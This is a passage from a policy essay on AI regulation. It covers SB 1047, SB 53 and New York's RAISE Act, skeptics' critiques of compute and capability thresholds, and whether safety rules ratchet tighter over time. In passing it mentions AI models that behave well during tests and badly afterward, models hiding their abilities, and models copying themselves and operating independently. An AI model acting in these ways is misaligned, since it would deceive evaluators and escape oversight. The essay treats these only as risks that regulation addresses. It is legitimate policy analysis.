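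The first of these is an argument against compute thresholds and points toward rules based on what a model can do. It could also justify a wider law than SB 1047. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. Ng nevertheless celebrated the veto in *A victory for innovation and open source* (2024) and called for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction".

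### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, one of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, and two other scholars to lead a group that would advise on frontier AI policy. Its report, published in June 2025, favored transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based his next bill, Senate Bill 53, on it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to boost innovation as well as protect the public.

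New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democrat from Manhattan, sponsored it in the Assembly. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as passed, June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
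| Main financial threshold | $100 million to train the model | $500 million in annual revenue | $100 million to train the model |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
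| Shutdown controls | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

SB 53 also dropped the annual audit. A developer that follows its own framework and reports truthfully meets the law's main requirements, no matter how dangerous its model is.

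The companies' positions shifted accordingly. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta, which had called the duties in SB 1047 unrealistic, described the new law as a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 but welcomed it after the signing as a path toward harmony with federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that the law took some account of start-ups but still objected that it regulated how developers build AI. The firm wanted any such regulation left to the federal government.

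Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on release, which was the only clause that could have stopped a dangerous model. They also cut the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

### From fighting bills to overriding states

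By then many opponents had shifted from criticizing the content of state bills to challenging states' power to pass them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting a federal safety rule in their place. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the provision. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defense bill failed later that year.

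President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, he called for legislation as well. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state laws placing undue burdens on AI.

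In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums), with more than $100 million. It favored a single national policy over a patchwork of state rules. In November it chose as its first target Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group's opening budget would have covered the maximum fines for 100 first violations under the final version of that law. In February 2026, Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

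### Which features drew the opposition?

The large companies seem to have cared most about liability and duties before release. Meta stopped objecting when SB 53 left out nearly everything it had complained about. This is imperfect evidence, because most of the leading developers had published safety frameworks by 2025, so the new law mainly required them to continue. Ng, LeCun and Mozilla worried more about open-weight models. The August amendments did little to address that concern, since a court could still have found the release of a dangerous model unreasonable.

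The objection to state action is harder to judge. Some who raised it were sincere, and a company that operates nationally has an obvious reason to dislike fifty sets of rules. But someone who objected only to states making the rules would have wanted a federal rule to replace theirs, and the 2025 moratorium did not include one.

Few opponents attacked the conditional form itself. Ng did when he rejected the label "hazardous capability", and the coalition letter did when it criticized the exemption for harmless models. Most of the others argued about who would pay, who would judge and what would happen to published weights. They later accepted SB 53, but that does not show they would accept an if-then rule set by the state, because SB 53 lets each company set both the "if" and the "then".

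## Why do skeptics distrust thresholds for future capabilities?

The opponents of SB 1047 mostly didn't dispute the idea of a threshold. Other critics, several of them academics, have questioned the "if" part of if-then commitments. They doubt that anyone can know how large the danger is, tell when a model has reached it, or hold the rest of the world to the same threshold. Some of their arguments count against compute thresholds but not capability thresholds. Others apply mainly to risk thresholds, which limit the estimated probability and severity of harm.

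### Can anyone estimate the risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters cannot justify a figure such as a 10% chance of human extinction to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but nobody has a theory of AI progress that would support such a calculation. Forecasters are left with their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

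These judgments vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. Among forecasters with strong track records, the median was 0.38%, and the lowest quarter put it near zero.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains an answer to this, a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster rates a one-in-a-million disaster as 10,000 times likelier than it is. But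 if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only 1% of events. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, the cautious one loses at most about 0.01 points on each of these, or 0.0001 points averaged over all events. Random variation would hide so small a gap until each had made around a hundred million forecasts, so a good record on elections cannot show that someone's estimate of extinction risk is right.

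Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, and that anyone who wants a restriction bears the burden of proof. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a judgment with no better statistical basis than the ones they criticize.

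If-then commitments were meant to avoid this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of capability milestones because such events are neither unique nor rare, and they want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Karnofsky proposed something close to this, although Narayanan and Kapoor would reject a pause in development.

Their argument is most damaging to risk thresholds, which are made up of the estimates they distrust. It affects capability thresholds only where someone has to decide how much ability is too much. Karnofsky's example drew the line at a one-in-ten chance that a malicious novice would succeed, and there is no long record of such attempts. Still, a controlled trial with a harmless stand-in could supply some evidence about novices, while no trial could supply evidence about the chance of extinction.

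### Speculative risks

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay the following year, Narayanan and Kapoor sorted risks by the kind of uncertainty behind them. They call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until later measurements settled the question. They see a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade as different because it depends on events that have not happened yet. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, as speculative, like the asteroid. For policy, they recommend resilience, including early warning systems, stronger defenses and wide access to AI for defenders.

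The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that anyone can draw this line between risks. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, a risk for which nobody has a precise model.

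The group adds that ignoring speculative risks would be dangerous even if the category made sense. In early March 2020, some observers discounted the risk of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread abroad as it had in Wuhan. This one example is weak evidence, since many other scares did not come true. But the group is right that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. A danger that is far off can also justify acting now. People wish that earlier generations had prescribed fewer antibiotics, and the group thinks people could come to feel a similar regret about AI, even if the crisis is decades away.

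The asteroid example supports if-then commitments more than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position. When astronomers find an object with a 2% chance of impact, it is sensible to keep measuring and to decide in advance what to do if the probability rises. A capability threshold is the same kind of plan. It suits misuse better than misalignment, because tests would miss a model that behaves well during them and badly afterward.

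Fei-Fei Li made a related complaint before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. According to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on 'science'*, Li wanted policy based on "science, not science fiction" and on present systems instead of visions of "utopia or apocalypse". She stressed that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness. A threshold for weapons advice doesn't depend on chatbots having any of these, since the harmful intention is the user's.

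Li's own institute, Stanford HAI, took a less dismissive view of safety. Its *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* agreed that AI consciousness was science fiction, but found it troubling that the summit gave safety less priority. Li had called SB 1047's thresholds arbitrary, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which she co-led, described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to plan for updating or replacing them.

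### Present costs and distant benefits

Some accelerationists also reject the premise that the far future should decide the matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that extinction would forfeit an immense number of future lives in space, so even a tiny reduction in its probability would outweigh the benefits of faster technology. These accelerationists reply that nobody can foresee effects that far ahead, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years. They add that AI systems that destroyed humanity might settle space themselves. They would therefore weigh the loss of the eight billion people alive today against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

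Accelerationists who reason this way might still accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by only one. Suppose AI medicine could save 100 million lives a year, which is a generous estimate. With eight billion people alive today, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 1.25 points. If AI would save only half as many people, the break-even point falls to about 0.6 points.

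This calculation requires estimates of extinction risk and of how much a delay would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one has a sound basis for estimating extinction risk, so an accelerationist cannot easily use both their argument and this calculation.

The thresholds in most safety frameworks and bills do not depend on concern for the far future. Someone who cares only about people alive today would also want to prevent the harms that SB 1047 targeted. The argument matters more for the "then" part of a commitment, because it implies that each year of a pause does some harm.

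Accelerationists also point out that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found. A conditional rule allows this kind of learning until a model reaches the threshold. The dispute is about abilities whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people before anyone learned from it.

### Is computation a good measure of danger?

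In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the compute thresholds in force at the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its abilities and a worse guide to its danger. In two years, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters raised their average score on a public leaderboard from 39% to 77%. Compute thresholds also treat two models trained with equal computation as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

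Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because she often compares models by their number of parameters. Training computation also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on much more text can use as much computation as a large one. Her evidence on biology is more direct. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

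Hooker's most important point was about inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. She cited estimates that some of these and similar techniques yield gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times a model's base level, and none of these gains are included in the training total. Reasoning models then made such techniques central to the industry. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the size of training runs could become less effective just as the risks grew. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that heavy use of inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference.

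A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, and that 165 would exceed the European threshold of 10^25. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentile of new models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk.

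Defenders of compute thresholds propose a more limited role for them. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), describe them as "one tool among many" and regard capability thresholds as a supplement. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. By September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) had described an emerging view in the literature that training computation is useful for initial screening but cannot support a whole system of rules.

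Hooker's argument therefore succeeds against any law that treats computation as a measure of danger. It is weaker against a law such as SB 53, which uses computation to choose the developers it covers, although such a law could still miss a dangerous model from a smaller firm. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, but Caputo expected the computation threshold to matter most in practice because officials lack the resources to assess every model.

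### Do tests measure the right thing?

Hooker counted the companies' responsible scaling policies among the measures that equate computation with risk, but the thresholds in those policies are based on abilities. Her evidence that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale is a reason to test for them directly. However, a model might fail a test with little computing power at inference and pass with more, so a developer has to judge how much a determined attacker could use.

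Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a skill is to test, the less it resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall and is a poor measure of the ability to prepare a legal filing. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which the site defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. Karnofsky acknowledged that written tests of biological knowledge have the same weakness.

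AI has since passed some of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2025. They thought its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but apparently modest. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. These tasks have checkable answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor discount tasks of that kind, but they are far longer than exam questions.

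Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and economic impact has held up well, though it gives little reason to worry less about misuse.

### What did other experts think?

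People who work on AI policy share several of these doubts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 of 379 invited experts rated 98 statements in September and October 2024, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Most invitations went to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, and the rest to other AI researchers. The organizers did not select people for their skepticism, and they acknowledged that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

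| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Weak model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and assess | 1.21 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and assess | 1.23 |
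| Developers should pause if they pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Passing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no release | 0.00 |

The experts favored capability thresholds while doubting the tests behind them, so someone can distrust the measurements without rejecting the rule. They were less willing to let a risk estimate decide anything automatically, a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Respondents from the private sector, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, worried less about weak evaluations than the others (an average of 0.67 against 1.46). They also tended to oppose using computation to select models for scrutiny, while the others supported it.

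### Who would be bound by the rules?

Even a well-measured threshold does not restrain a developer who ignores it. Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argued against global controls on this ground in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). Koonin is not a risk skeptic. He warned that AI was already making biological weapons harder to control, and wrote that the question "is not whether the concern is warranted" but whether the proposed remedies fit the problem.

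Koonin compared AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that satellites can detect and international inspectors can examine. A biological weapons program leaves fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. He argued that AI training leaves no distinctive traces. From outside, a data center training a model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. Countries also tend to abandon agreements that become burdensome, and AI brings both military power and better medicine. Secretive governments could therefore cheat while open societies complied visibly.

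This seems overstated for the most advanced models. Koonin's example is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, which is small by frontier standards. Caputo noted that the largest training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys ways to use the hardware itself to check compliance with laws and treaties. It also notes that better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given ability requires, so Koonin's objection will grow stronger for abilities that exist today.

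The objection applies to both capability and compute thresholds, but capability thresholds are harder to enforce across borders, even though they measure danger better. If a country does not cooperate, an inspector might still be able to count its chips from outside, but could not test what a model can do without access to it.

Koonin did not extend his argument to domestic oversight. He doubted that mandatory safety tests before release would work, but he wanted American laboratories to record their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents for a designated government body. He also saw merit in having examiners who, like bank examiners, could require safeguards before a problem became a crisis. Such an examiner could enforce something very like an if-then rule, but would decide when the condition had been met.

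## Do thresholds lead to ever stricter rules?

Many libertarians fear officials like the examiner Koonin suggested, who would have the power to decide when a model has become dangerous. They expect a regulatory ratchet, in which rules tighten more easily than they loosen. Later tightening was the largest item in the invented cost estimate for a skeptic. Whatever their view of AI, someone could find the first version of a rule reasonable and still oppose it because later versions might be stricter.

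### How a mild rule could tighten

The argument begins with the point that someone must judge whether a model has reached the threshold. When a government writes the rule, that job usually goes to an office with a staff, a budget and the power to demand information. The final version of New York's RAISE Act created such an office inside the state's financial regulator. People whose job is to look for danger will probably find reasons to ask for wider powers.

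A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year even if nobody amends it, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today.

| Assumed yearly fall in the cost of computing | Cost of 10^26 operations after five years | Operations that $100 million buys after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $32.8 million | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 30% | $16.8 million | 5.9 × 10^26 |
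| 40% | $7.8 million | 1.3 × 10^27 |

If costs fall 30% a year, a $100 million training run would cost about $16.8 million after five years and $2.8 million after ten. A law written for a few very large companies would then cover ordinary start-ups.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Transformer favors a two-stage system in which regulators test every model above a compute threshold but restrict a model only if the results justify it. A newly covered developer with a harmless model would then pay only for testing. Even so, evaluations costing $5 million would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and about 30% to that of a $16.8 million run.

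A financial condition can prevent this widening. SB 1047 covered newly trained models only if the computing cost more than $100 million, so with costs falling 30% a year, its effective threshold would have risen to about 5.9 × 10^26 operations in five years. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 has no such condition. Being cheap to train does not make a model less dangerous, but by then there might be many equally capable models, in which case one more would add little risk.

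Another part of the argument is that an official who clears a model that later helps someone kill thousands of people will face an inquiry, while one who delays a useful model for a year probably won't be blamed, because the patients it would have helped never find out. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) lists this kind of "omission bias" as one reason to expect costly rules on misuse as well as reasonable ones.

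Officials with these incentives would lower thresholds and add duties. Some advocates want officials to have the power to do so. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for international limits on AI, would let an agency lower the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe, for example once there were "provable safety guarantees". Algorithms improve every year, and nobody can yet offer such a guarantee for a frontier model, so the limit would probably only fall.

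The AI Act also lets the European Commission amend its threshold as technology changes, and *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators keep such thresholds up to date. But it is less obvious here whether updates would make the rules stricter, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

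Pressure toward stricter rules doesn't show that rules will tighten, because the argument includes no measure of the opposing pressure. Companies have money and good reasons to resist, and politicians want economic growth.

### Where would the restrictions end?

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor gave a different reason to expect escalation. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it relies on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. On this scale, they rate voluntary testing before release as fairly low and export controls on chips as modest.

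Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the milder measures will stop working. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. A rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation therefore delays its spread by only a few months, unless the government also restricts open-weight models and paid access to capable ones, which would require licensing. They ask people who propose extraordinary measures to say "where they would draw the line". If proponents can't, Narayanan and Kapoor think it reasonable to expect the proponents' demands to keep growing as AI improves. They add that AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, so the government's new powers could become permanent.

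Narayanan and Kapoor want the other side to name the rules it would refuse. This is a fair question to put to designers of if-then commitments, because a capability threshold sets where restrictions start but not where they end. Transformer has similarly challenged skeptics to name the evidence that would change their minds. Some advocates have at least a partial answer. In November 2026 Amodei called for slower progress but described stopping or pausing AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so his objection to stopping is conditional.

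Narayanan and Kapoor support their case with examples from the 1990s. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet.

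Court rulings and executive action undid the encryption controls, and Congress eventually passed a narrower version of Feinstein's bill that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Both cases are evidence against a ratchet. Narayanan and Kapoor's own counterexample fits a ratchet better. They write that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance, an increase in government power that the public accepted.

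A skeptic can still learn something from the two retreats. The encryption dispute lasted most of a decade, during which the controls burdened programmers and companies. The controls fell because people fought them, so their end gives today's opponents little reason to relax. Feinstein's bill also fits the part of the argument about blame, since the sweeping draft followed a disaster and the narrower law came later. But Congress narrowed the bill before passing it, so the case doesn't show how a rule changes once it is in force.

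### Rules that drift from their purpose

Tabarrok's argument is more troubling for safety advocates because it applies even if the danger is real. He argues that even a successful campaign can produce rules that work against its purpose. His main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He considers the success of the movement behind it a reasonable upper bound on what AI safety lobbying could achieve. He writes that the law now obstructs clean energy and has exemptions for oil and gas but none for wind or solar farms.

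Advocacy can also end up supporting unrelated causes. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress in 2023, a senator quoted his warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs.

One reader, signing as tlevin, replied that a single failure proves little. Tabarrok would have to show, tlevin argued, that failures are more common, or more relevant to AI, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC rules are also an example of the ratchet. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and within five years they had agreed to end it almost entirely. The rule tightened quickly because the evidence grew stronger, and few people now regret it, so skeptics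 have reason to fear only tightening that evidence doesn't justify.

Some people who take AI risk seriously share that fear. Replying to Tabarrok, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. He thought the rules the second group considered sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, by leading to totalitarianism or by giving control to governments that were worse than companies at making AI safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he had lost faith in rules built on evaluations and safeguards, feared such rules would end up sparing the biggest companies. He still wanted regulation because he thought the odds were worse without it.

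Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute comes closer to arguing that rules only ever get stricter. In his September 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, he said that European regulators treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some future crime. He said this attitude turns into "mountains of red tape" and has devastated Europe's digital economy. His claim is about a whole style of regulation, and it doesn't separate the effect of strict rules from the effects of other differences, such as Europe's smaller capital markets.

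Thierer's own principle is also conditional. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes it as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to address specific abuses. A well-made capability threshold is one way to decide when a threat has become concrete. The disagreement seems to be about who should decide and what they could do after that.

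### What happened to the rules already adopted?

If thresholds led to ever stricter rules, most of the rules adopted since 2023 should have become stricter. The table lists the main changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, the European Union's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI. The entries for Anthropic come from the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from Williams and Freund.

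| Date | Rule | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Ability to copy itself and operate independently no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; regular evaluations every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| January 2025 | US executive order of 2023 | President Trump revokes it, with its compute thresholds | Nothing |
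| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Company drops its promise to define tests for each new safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Persuasion no longer tracked; safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | New research on risks such as models hiding their abilities |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Nothing |
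| July 2025 | EU guidelines | General-purpose models start at 10^23 operations, up from 10^22 in the draft | Nothing; the 10^25 threshold stays |
| November 2025 | EU proposal | Rules on high-risk uses start up to 16 months later | Commission's AI Office supervises more systems |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Company drops its promise to pause alone; protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
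| April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | Nothing | A company trust can request outside review of risk reports |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Fewer employees see complete risk reports | Company must disclose that it has removed material from public versions |

The pattern of changes looks very little like a ratchet toward stricter rules. Most of the added duties concern reporting and oversight, while the changes that loosened rules include the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause and the end of an entire executive order. Counting the changes would be misleading, though, because they differ so much in importance.

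Skeptics should welcome some of the loosening. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and operate independently, at the level it had first specified, would not need the stronger safeguards. It made that threshold a checkpoint for further testing instead, dropping a requirement that would likely have imposed the safeguards unnecessarily before it had taken effect.

Other changes are harder to defend. The May 2025 revision narrowed a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it. Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, so theft by insiders mattered less. That argument may be sound, but the timing makes it easy to suspect that a company will lower a standard as it becomes expensive to meet.

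The promise to pause also weakened in stages. The 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund note that the original version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version removed the promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its rivals can make a strong case that their models are safe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

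Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged candor, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. This incentive is roughly the reverse of the official's in the ratchet argument. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return.

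People worried about catastrophe complained loudly. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise worthless. Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he conceded that readers could easily have thought it more binding.

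Companies can also tighten their practices, but a decision they can reverse at will is not a ratchet either. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it. On 30 November 2026 the company delayed its next model by six weeks to improve protections against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

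### Do laws behave differently?

AI laws have often become milder so far, even though a law should be harder to loosen than a company's policy, since a legislature has to act. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did, and in 2026 New York amended the RAISE Act to remove its ban on releasing dangerous models, as legislators had agreed with the governor when she signed it. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses of AI, then delayed it the following year. Thierer, in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, describes the state's lawmakers as "scrambling to fix their own mistakes". He meant this as a warning about hasty regulation, and companies did face uncertainty, but Colorado's case also shows legislators reopening a law because it was too burdensome.

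In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers worldwide have come to believe that dismantling safety oversight will make their countries secure by helping them dominate AI. Abiri opposes this view, so he has no motive to reassure libertarians. If he is right, competition between countries has shaped policy more than officials' fear of blame.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The ratchet argument is about offices that grow over many years, but most of the legal changes came before the rules took effect or soon afterward. There has also been no AI disaster on the scale these rules are meant to prevent, so the evidence can't test the prediction about blame for the months after one, when that prediction is hardest to dismiss.

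Demands have clearly grown, even where rules have not. Anthropic spent years advocating transparency requirements. Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation also includes testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He is not alone, as *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and eight days later *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) called it inadequate. Anthropic's plans include a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk increases. Its designers see this as the conditional idea applied to law, but a libertarian might reasonably ask whether the policies will ever be relaxed.

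When companies loosen their promises, the pressure for laws may grow. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If competition keeps companies from restraining themselves voluntarily, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Skeptics who welcome the weakening of Anthropic's policy therefore have reason to be concerned about what the company now asks of Congress.

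### What would reassure a skeptic?

Lawmakers could limit tightening by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This suits capability thresholds because Karnofsky himself expected many early tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But JOLT Digest, a legal commentary site at Harvard, warns that legislators may win over opponents by promising a later review, only for the temporary law to become permanent. Vague renewal criteria also leave companies unsure whether a law will continue. Congress does sometimes let such laws lapse, as it did with the federal assault weapons ban in 2004, ten years after passing it.

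Indexing a threshold to cover a fixed share of new models, as Hooker proposed, would prevent falling computing costs from bringing a larger share under the rules. But a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon remains dangerous after larger models appear, and an indexed threshold would no longer cover it. Indexing would therefore address skeptics' concern about ever stricter rules, but give people worried about AI risk less protection than they wanted.

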